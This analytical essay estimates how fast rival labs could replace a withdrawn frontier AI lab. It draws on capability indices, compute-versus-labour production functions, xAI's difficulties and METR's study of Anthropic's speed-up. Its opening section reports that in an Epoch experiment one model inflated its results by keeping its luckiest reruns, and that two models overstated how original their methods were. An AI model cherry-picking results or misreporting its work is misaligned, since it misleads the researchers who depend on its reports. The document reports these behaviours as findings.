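AI systems might help rivals rediscover a method that the departed lab kept secret. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested something similar at Epoch AI. They chose a training technique from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the paper to invent an equally good technique. Each model started from a strong existing method and had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments but no internet access.

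OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol achieved 35% on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from rerunning near-identical experiments and keeping the luckiest results. Both models overstated how original and useful their methods were, so a lab relying on them would have to check their work carefully.

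Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data had probably included the paper, but none matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. If this is typical, a rival could read a departed lab's notes and still need skilled people to make the methods work.

The test is weaker evidence of how fast a rival lab could rediscover a method. A rival would have hundreds of experienced researchers working with the AI, and far more compute. OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied 3,000 GPU-hours in about 12 seconds. But the models had a specific score to improve, while a rival wouldn't know what kind of method it was missing. The test also covered only one technique.

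AI systems do better when somebody else chooses the problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight research tasks while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months, so AI may now be better at reducing the number of experiments needed than at finding better answers.

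Together, these results suggest that AI could help a rival a lot once its researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a compatible conclusion from two case studies: agents make progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but research results often aren't. Models are improving quickly enough that this could change within a year.

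### How far apart the labs are

The current gaps between labs show how well all these routes work together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

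GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index. The frontier rose by 19 points in about 14 months, so Google's three-point gap amounted to roughly two months of progress. If either Anthropic or OpenAI had withdrawn in October, the other would still have had a public model just as good on this measure, although the field could have improved more slowly afterwards.

These scores cover only released models. A lab may be further ahead with models it uses internally, or in areas the tests measure badly. The gaps can also change quickly. Google's best score in early September was 157, for a smaller model, so a comparison made a few weeks earlier would have made Google look much further behind.

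Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Still, a departed lab couldn't withdraw open-weight models, so they roughly limit how far publicly available technology could fall behind.

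Epoch AI argues that Chinese and open-model labs can't fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Copying richer labs doesn't fully close the gap, because those labs can also copy the poorer ones, especially when their models are open. This argument applies mainly to labs with that little compute. OpenAI and Google have chip fleets at least as large as Anthropic's, so they could use nearly everything they learned from it.

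Rivals would also lose a source of new ideas. Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% rise in R&D at firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. If a departed lab had done a fifth of the field's relevant research and the effect worked in reverse, each rival would lose about 4% to 6% of its value. Market value doesn't measure capability, so this only hints that spillovers matter but aren't the main factor.

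### Catching up at 16 to 60 times a year

Followers can also match an older model's performance with much less compute than the original lab used. MIRI measured how quickly the required compute falls, using a series of scores on a combined test, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score, it plotted the smallest amount of training compute any model had needed to reach it over time, and fitted a line. The required compute fell about 60-fold per year by a weighted average of the lines, and 16-fold by the median.

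One reader objected that the result was mainly due to a few inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a huge amount of compute for their capability, so the next models to match them looked like great advances. The author recalculated without them, which lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The reader then accepted that these two models weren't the main cause.

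The separate lines range from a twofold reduction per year to almost 30,000-fold, and the data leave out many closed models because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they used. Newer models may also have been trained more directly for the tests. The author estimates an overall reduction of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

A lab with the leader's compute but a third of its efficiency would need about 4.4 months to reach the leader's present level at 20-fold growth a year, 4.8 months at 16-fold and 3.2 months at 60-fold. These times are close to the four months calculated earlier for a threefold advantage. A lab with equal methods but a tenth of the compute would need 7 to 10 months, which roughly fits the lag of the open-weight models.

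However, rivals catch up this fast partly because they have a leader to follow. They can distil the leader's models, and they know what level of performance is possible. Once they passed the departed lab's last public model, they would have to find further improvements themselves. Their progress would then slow to the frontier's pace, which Ho and colleagues estimated as a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

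### A lab with chips but no leading model

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest counterexample to the o1 case's suggestion that knowledge spreads easily. If it did, any lab with enough chips should be near the frontier. xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, had some of the world's largest clusters, but in March Musk wrote that it "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt (Fortune, 2026). Six of its twelve co-founders had left since January, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*, and two remained alongside Musk.

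Musk said then that Grok was behind in coding and that xAI would catch up by the middle of the year. He hired two executives from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes an April deal in which Cursor agreed to share data and intellectual property with SpaceX in return for compute. SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, reports that Musk told Cursor's staff in August that his AI company had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing.

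The gap was still there in November. 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes Musk telling employees that they trailed Anthropic and OpenAI and that renting chips to competitors would earn more than using them all for Grok. In August he had briefly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also asked some engineers to justify their chip use every week. So eight months of effort, with plenty of money and hardware, hadn't been enough to catch up.

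xAI appears to have had plenty of hardware but lacked the know-how to use it well. A person who had seen an internal memo told The Information that the company was getting only about 11% of the theoretical computing power of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at another lab called this appallingly low, though most competitors find it hard to get above 40%. A more skilled team that reached 40% might have done the same work with about 138,000 chips.

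The simplest alternative explanation is that xAI wasn't rich in compute. That could explain part of the gap, since at the end of 2025 it was using about half as much compute as Anthropic and about a third as much as OpenAI. But a lab held back mainly by a shortage of chips would be unlikely to lease a whole data centre to Anthropic and then rent more chips to Google. SpaceX also had a financial reason to rent them out, because it listed its shares in June and wanted to show investors some income, but the decision still suggests that xAI couldn't make equally good use of the chips.

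Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called xAI "kind of a failure" and blamed the departure of its founding team, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). The timing makes this less convincing as a full explanation. Epoch AI thinks xAI was already using compute inefficiently for Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025, before most of the 2026 departures. People may have left partly because the lab was falling behind.

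Data could matter as much as skill. Anthropic had many more programmers among its customers, and so more examples of where its models failed at real work. Cursor's users could give xAI some examples of this kind, which may be why SpaceX was willing to trade compute for them. Poor management is another possibility, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from missing know-how, because much of what a good lab knows is how to organise the work.

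Meta is a second, less detailed example. At the end of 2025 it was using nearly as much compute as Anthropic, but it had reportedly considered abandoning its largest Llama 4 model and was rebuilding its research team. Together, the two cases make it hard to believe that chips and public papers are enough, or that a lab can quickly buy whatever else it needs, though neither proves that tacit knowledge was the missing input.

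### What nuclear weapons designers couldn't write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied a more extreme loss of know-how in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The American weapons designers they interviewed described relying on judgement learned from older colleagues and nuclear tests. The sociologists argued that if everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, this judgement would be lost when the designers died, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the skill even with the documents.

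The atomic bomb took a long time to copy. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in April 1943 and tested its first bomb 27 months later. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American design from spies, but didn't test its copy until August 1949, four years after the original. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947, with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested one in October 1952. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so a lack of know-how accounts for only part of these delays.

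Much less knowledge would be lost if one AI lab withdrew than if a whole profession ended. Several other labs would still have people training frontier models, and many of those people would have solved similar problems. They could also test an idea in hours or days, while weapons designers might wait months for a test. The comparison with weapons design fits better if several leading labs stop at once, or if only one team has the lost skill and nobody else has needed it.

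### How long recovery might take

The ranges below are rough guesses at how long a strong rival, such as OpenAI or Google if Anthropic withdrew, would take to train a model that uses the missing method. They start at the withdrawal and assume that the rival already has enough chips.

| What the rival has to work from | Months to a trained model |
|---|---|
| The lab's code, weights and notes, with many of its staff | 1–3 |
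| A released product that shows the method works | 2–6 |
| Former staff who know an unreleased method, but no records | 3–8 |
| Only rumours, or nothing | 6–24 |

The range for a released product is based mainly on the reasoning models that followed o1. The range for former staff includes time to hire them, rebuild their tools and rerun experiments, but it could be too short if the method depended on a whole team. The last range is the least certain, because a rival might already be working on the same idea when the lab withdrew and could then finish in less than six months.

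A weaker rival would take longer in every row. xAI's experience suggests that a lab with many chips but poor training systems could need more than a year to reach the frontier, even after hiring people who knew what to do. This delay wouldn't matter much if the strongest rivals were willing to continue, since the first lab to recover a method sets the new frontier. It would matter more if they stopped too and only labs like xAI were left to replace them.

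## How far extra compute makes up for missing ideas, and the reverse

A rival looking for a lost method could search faster by running more experiments, if it had the chips, or manage with fewer if its researchers chose them well. If it could get the departed lab's chips but not its people, its gain would therefore depend partly on how easily compute and research labour can replace each other.

A lab with a worse training method can also make up for it by using more compute in the training run. But that doesn't help it find the better method, and it needs the extra compute again for every new model.

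### A formula for research output

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI labs:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the lab's effective research effort, K is its research compute, L is its research labour, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a lab minimising its costs would raise its ratio of compute to researchers if researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute.

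Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas function. The kitchen whose output was the square root of ovens times cooks was an example, with γ equal to one half. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in the kitchen that needed one cook for each oven.

Suppose γ is one half, and a lab with one unit of compute and one of labour doubles only its compute. If σ is 2.58, ρ is about 0.61, and 2^0.61 is about 1.53. The average of 1.53 and 1 is 1.26, and raising that to the power of 1/0.61 gives 1.47, so research effort rises by 47%. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The average of ½ and 1 is ¾, and its inverse is 1.33, so effort rises by only 33%.

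The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting value.

| Elasticity (σ) | Compute up by half | Compute doubled | Compute up tenfold | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a 50% increase, it hardly matters whether the elasticity σ is 0.5 or 2.58. It matters much more when a lab tries to replace a large loss. If the same lab lost half of its research labour, it would need 62% more compute to restore its research effort if σ is 2.58, and 100% more if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no amount of compute would be enough.

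The bottom row depends on the lab starting with compute and labour in balance. With fixed proportions, a lab with more good ideas than it has chips to test would get the full benefit of extra compute until the two balanced, and a lab with idle chips would get none.

Whitfill and Wu assume that a lab's methods improve at a rate of θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the lab's current methods, F is its research effort, and θ sets the overall scale. The exponent φ determines whether further improvements become easier or harder to find as methods get better. The exponent λ is at most 1, to account for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, for example, 20% more research effort makes progress only about 14% faster.

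### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's ratio of compute to staff with the relative prices of the two. Suppose a lab spends equal amounts on compute and salaries, and the price of compute halves. If σ is 1, it will still spend equal amounts. If σ is 2.58, it will spend about $3 on compute for each dollar of salaries, and if σ is 0.5, it will spend about 71 cents.

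The basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. A second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

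The answers differ because fixed-size experiments became cheaper while frontier-sized ones became more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a quarter of what it was, but the largest training runs grow 100-fold. A fixed-size experiment costs a quarter as much, while a frontier-sized one costs 25 times as much. The labs' spending shifted from staff towards compute, which suggests they were using compute in place of labour if it was getting cheaper, but if experiments were getting more expensive, the labs were probably paying more because they couldn't do without them.

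For a rival trying to recover a lost method, the better estimate depends on the method. If small runs are enough to test it, clever researchers can save a lot of compute by trying many versions at that scale. If it helps only at large scale, like the scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the rival has to run big experiments.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right in general. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. The first estimate also depends on the data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduced it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently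 reduced it to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements.

One reader of an early version pointed out that the method implied OpenAI had spent about $30 million on research compute in 2023 and 2024 together, when it was known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that such an error wouldn't change σ as long as it was unrelated to prices. That is true, but it doesn't explain what the rest of the money was spent on.

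### The argument over an intelligence explosion

Whitfill and Wu investigated whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any new chips. Researchers at Epoch AI had objected that, if experiments are essential, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought then set out this objection at length. Forethought's own modelling uses an elasticity of 1, which means scarce compute slows research but never completely stops it from speeding up.

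Some readers thought Whitfill and Wu had overstated how scarce compute is. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs grow, so an intelligence explosion could happen even if they are complements. Whitfill accepted this for experiments of a fixed capability. In the version with frontier-sized experiments, the gain cancels out because the lab would use the same efficiency to build a more capable frontier model, and its experiments would have to grow to match.

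A lab can avoid that problem by holding the capability of its experimental models fixed while the compute they need falls. This fits a rival replacing a departed lab quite well, because the rival is trying to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Each improvement in its methods therefore reduces the compute its experiments need. Once it passes that level, its experiments have to grow again, and compute becomes harder to replace with better methods.

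A newer objection is that much of the measured improvement in efficiency may come from scale-dependent innovations, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests. If so, algorithmic progress would slow sharply when compute stopped growing, and researchers without more chips would achieve much less than one would expect from the historical figures.

Davidson replied to this argument in November 2026 with an example that uses invented numbers. Suppose the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. A lab discovers the design, scales up its training for several years, and then counts the whole fourfold gain as algorithmic progress. During an explosion with fixed compute, it would have got only the 1.1-fold gain.

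He thinks labs avoid most of this error because they compare each model with a recent one. In his example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the lab reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the lab should train a model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The gap between 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold would compound over several years, but it is much smaller than the gap between 1.1-fold and fourfold.

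By the same numbers, scale-dependence would probably matter little for a strong rival that took over some of a departed lab's chips. If the advantage of mixture of experts grows steadily between Davidson's two points, a training run 50% larger makes the method only about 5% more efficient. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose about 23% of the method's advantage. These numbers are still invented, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish real measurements.

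### What past inventions cost

Another way to judge how much compute research needs is to look at how much researchers used for ideas that worked. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

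The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the Transformer's main calculation, took about 6 × 10²⁰. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, for example, a technique for splitting a model's memory across many chips, on machines with nearly 600 times the capacity used for the Transformer.

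Barnett then found that a legal cap on compute equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US restrictions on chip exports probably wouldn't stop rival countries from finding new methods.

This suggests that the strongest rivals already have enough compute to rediscover most individual ideas. The number of operations used for these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations. The research chips that Anthropic was probably using at the end of 2025 could do that many in about an hour. A hundred failed attempts of the same size would take about four days.

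But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in the paper introducing each idea. He left out most failures, earlier work the idea built on, and later tests at larger scale, so developing each idea took more compute than he counted, perhaps much more. He also had to leave out the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and everything after pretraining. A method for large-scale reinforcement learning might take far more compute to develop than anything in his catalogue.

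Caps would also have changed what researchers did. Barnett points out that people with less compute might run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner. They might also look for different ideas that suit small budgets. A rival that got no chips from a departed lab could adapt in the same way, so it would probably lose less than a simple count of experiments implies.

### When compute grows more slowly

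Treating compute as the only scarce input gives a very different result. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system can complete in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's spending on research and training compute also grew at a steady rate. They assume that experiments produce better methods and that research labour isn't a separate limit. Under these assumptions, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will also grow half as fast.

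They tested one part of the theory on models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Within each family, the training methods stayed the same while compute varied. Capability rose with compute at a similar, fairly steady rate in both, though it began to level off for the largest models. Part of the levelling-off disappeared when they corrected for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had divided compute between model size and data.

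Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. When they added research labour as an input, with about two-thirds of the weight, halving the growth of compute slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour made so little difference partly because compute affects progress through both experiments and the size of the final training run.

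In their theory, if a rival's research compute jumps by half and then resumes its usual growth, its progress speeds up for a while and later returns to the old rate. The rival keeps a head start equal to the time its compute would normally take to grow by half, which is about three and a half to four and a half months at growth of three- to fourfold a year. Since the theory ignores labour, the real head start would probably be shorter.

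Barnett's findings and this model are compatible because they measure different things. A single idea can take little compute to find, while steady progress requires a lab to find hundreds of ideas, discard the bad ones and check that the good ones work together at full size. A rival might therefore need little extra compute to find one missing method, but a lot to replace a departed lab's whole research programme.

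### Compute that buys researchers

So far, compute has meant experiments and training, and labour has meant people. Whitfill and Wu end their estimates in 2024 because they assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Once an AI system can do a researcher's work, they write labour as H + A × K_inf / c, where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available to run AI researchers, A is the efficiency of the lab's software, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs.

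A lab with more chips can then run more experiments and also more AI researchers to design them. Suppose a lab has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, half of them people and half AI systems. If it gets 50% more compute and splits it between experiments and AI researchers in the same proportions as before, it can run 50% more experiments and has the equivalent of 1,250 researchers. If all its researchers were people, it could still run the extra experiments but would have only 1,000 researchers.

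This makes compute more valuable and people easier to replace, but research still needs experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs, and a shortage of either can hold back research. Human labour can still be a bottleneck if AI can do only part of the work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology gradually shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, but research can't easily proceed without the tasks that remain.

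A lab that runs a weaker model can't necessarily match a stronger one by running twice as many copies, just as 20 inexperienced researchers might not find what one good researcher would. If Anthropic withdrew and took its internal models with it, a rival could run only its own best AI researcher on the freed chips. OpenAI's best public model scores about as well as Anthropic's, so OpenAI would get nearly as much research from each chip as Anthropic would have. A lab several months behind would get less.

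A simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a sense of the trade-off. He estimates that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. "Labour" here means how much faster the staff effectively work. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he defines a fourfold acceleration as help so useful that the company would give it up only if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one. (Mythos is one of Anthropic's Claude models, and he doubted that it had such a large effect.)

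Kwa (2026) applied this formula to a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their overall output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Because compute also limits research, the lab's research would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling its speed through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour.

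Kwa gives several reasons why eight times the code might not mean eight times the useful work, including that AI tends to write longer programs and that people ask it for tools they would not have bothered to write themselves. If the code were 1.8 times as wordy, the rise in researchers' output could be closer to twofold. Some of Kwa's colleagues at the evaluation group METR disagree with the assumptions. A few months later, METR had a chance to study the question from inside Anthropic.

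### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR sent a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, training compute, how much employees used AI, and the performance of released and unreleased models.

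METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

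The answer ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it might not carry over to messier work.

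METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74, which is close to Kwa's 1.77. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures rest on rough judgements. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Karthik Tadepalli accepts this but argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that compute for experiments may explain a lot of it. When AI makes researchers more productive, he reasons, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible lab gives them more compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase, and 55% of METR's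 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli's estimate assumes that Anthropic could add research compute as fast as AI raised its researchers' productivity. Chips were scarce and expensive for much of 2026, so Anthropic may not have managed this, in which case AI labour would account for more of the speed-up. Its true share probably lies between the two estimates. This matters for rivals because any lab with a good enough model could get a speed-up that comes from AI labour alone, while one that also needs many more experiments would favour labs with spare chips.

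Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it, but not what the material was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that largely on trust.

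### Better experiments instead of more chips

*TasteVal*, the test of how well AI designs experiments, gives more direct evidence of how far good judgement can replace compute. Oliver Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They paid each one to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them a research problem and up to 40 hours on a single H100. The AI models got the same problems and budget.

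Claude Opus 5.5 cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. For problems like these, choosing experiments as well as Opus 5.5 does helps as much as making the chip 2.3 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, 2.3 times the compute would make a lab's research about 45% faster.

This does not show that a rival could do without more than half of its chips, because the tasks were small, with quick results and clear scores, and someone else had chosen the problems. Models did much worse in Epoch AI's rediscovery test, where they had to invent a training technique themselves. Experiments close to the size of a frontier model also take longer and are harder to repeat, which leaves less room for trial and error.

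*TasteVal* also shows why extra chips might not help a rival in proportion to their number. Jaffe and Sherburn measured serial compute, which is compute used to run experiments one after another. A longer series gives a researcher more chances to learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while a bigger cluster mainly allows more experiments in each round. If finding a method takes ten rounds, and each depends on the last, a rival with twice as many chips still has to go through ten rounds, although it may choose better after each one. A departed lab's chips would mostly let a rival run more experiments at once.

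### What half as much compute again would buy

Suppose a strong rival takes over enough chips to raise its research compute by half, while its human staff stays the same. Greenblatt's formula gives compute a weight of 0.45. The labour weight that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI implies a compute weight of 0.33. The table shows how much faster the rival's methods would improve under each weight, including the effect of the extra AI researchers it could run. It assumes that AI and human researchers can fully replace each other and that nobody duplicates work.

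| Share of research labour that AI does | Compute's weight 0.33 | Compute's weight 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 20% |
| A quarter | 24% | 28% |
| Half | 33% | 36% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Duplicated work would lower these figures. With a λ of 0.7, the lowest falls from 14% to 10%, and the figure for a lab where AI does a quarter of the work falls from 28% to 19%. A reader of an early version of Whitfill and Wu's paper independently guessed that doubling Anthropic's chips would raise its research output by only 18%, which implies a gain of about 10% from half as many chips again. AI's share of the work was probably still below half in late 2026, since in one extrapolation of Anthropic's data Claude doesn't lead the company's research until the middle of 2027.

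The rival's pace would therefore plausibly rise by 10% to 35%, and about 20% is a reasonable single guess for a lab like OpenAI or Google. The rival could also use 50% more compute in its next training run. On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, that would be a one-time gain worth about a month and a half of frontier progress.

Some labs would fall outside the range. With 50% more chips, a rival whose researchers already had many good experiments waiting to run could speed up by nearly 50%. A lab like xAI, which was reportedly using its chips very inefficiently, might gain almost nothing from the same increase and could gain much more by learning to use its existing chips well.

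## Working out the delay and checking it against the pauses of 2026

A rival that works 20% faster with a departed lab's chips may still reach the next level of capability later than that lab would have. It starts behind, has to wait for the chips, and can no longer learn from the leader. A simple formula can estimate the delay in months from these effects. The formula is only an illustration, and the first example uses round numbers.

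The formula measures progress in months of the leader's usual progress, so the leader would have advanced by one such month every calendar month if it had stayed. The runner-up starts L months behind. Losing the leader's ideas slows it by a fraction k, so at first it advances by only 1 − k each month. In month T it takes over chips that raise its research compute by a fraction x, and its pace becomes (1 − k)(1 + x)^a. The exponent a is the response to compute. If a is 0, extra chips make no difference, and if a is 1, 50% more compute makes progress 50% faster. After H months:

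Delay = L + H − (1 − k) × [T + (H − T) × (1 + x)^a]

L + H is how far the leader would have got, measured from the runner-up's starting point. The rest is the progress the runner-up actually makes.

Suppose the rival starts 4 months behind, loses 10% of its pace, and gets 50% more research compute after 6 months, with *a* = 0.4. In the first 6 months it makes 5.4 months of progress. Since 1.5^0.4 is about 1.18, its pace then rises to about 1.06, and it makes 19.1 months of progress in the next 18. After two years it has covered 24.5 of the 28 months it needed, so the delay is 3.5 months.

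The table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the example | Delay after two years (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| No chips ever reach the rival | 6.4 |
| The chips arrive after 3 months | 3.1 |
| The rival loses 5% of its pace | 2.2 |
| The rival loses 30% of its pace | 9.0 |
| The rival starts 2 months behind | 1.5 |

A rival keeps all of its own chips when the leader leaves, so a transfer of the leader's chips can only shorten the delay. In this example, it shortens the delay by 2.9 months. However, if customers arrived before the chips and took up a fifth of the rival's research compute for the first six months, the delay would grow by about half a month.

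Getting the chips three months sooner shortens the delay by less than half a month, because the rival's pace rises by only 18% when they arrive. The loss of pace matters more because it lasts for the whole two years. With these chips, a rival that loses less than about 15% of its pace ends up moving faster than the leader would have, so the delay slowly shrinks. If it loses more than that, it falls further behind every month. An estimate of the delay should therefore specify a date. In the same example, the delay is 4.2 months after one year and 2.8 months after three.

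### Values for a withdrawal by Anthropic

Some of the round numbers can be replaced with better estimates. In late October 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored as well as Anthropic's, and Google's was about two months behind. But the labs also have unreleased models. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic model for internal use only that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the improvement is smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Nobody outside the labs can compare these two models, so two months is a reasonable value for L, with some allowance for differences that don't appear in the public scores.

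A 50% increase in research compute is probably too high for most rivals. If the four largest rivals used half their chips for research at the end of 2025, Anthropic's research chips came to about 29% of theirs. One rival could get more than its share, but 30% is a better starting point. The only figure for k with any evidence behind it is about 5%, which comes indirectly from a study of company values. The response to compute can stay at 0.4, which is within the range of published estimates.

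One way to find the binding constraint is to imagine giving rivals each input on the first day. The table shows the results for four kinds of withdrawal over two years. "All the knowledge" means rivals start level with Anthropic and don't slow down afterwards.

| What the lab does | Delay (months) | With the chips on day one | With all the knowledge on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes; rivals train on its chips after 4 months | 1.1 | 0.7 | −2.2 |
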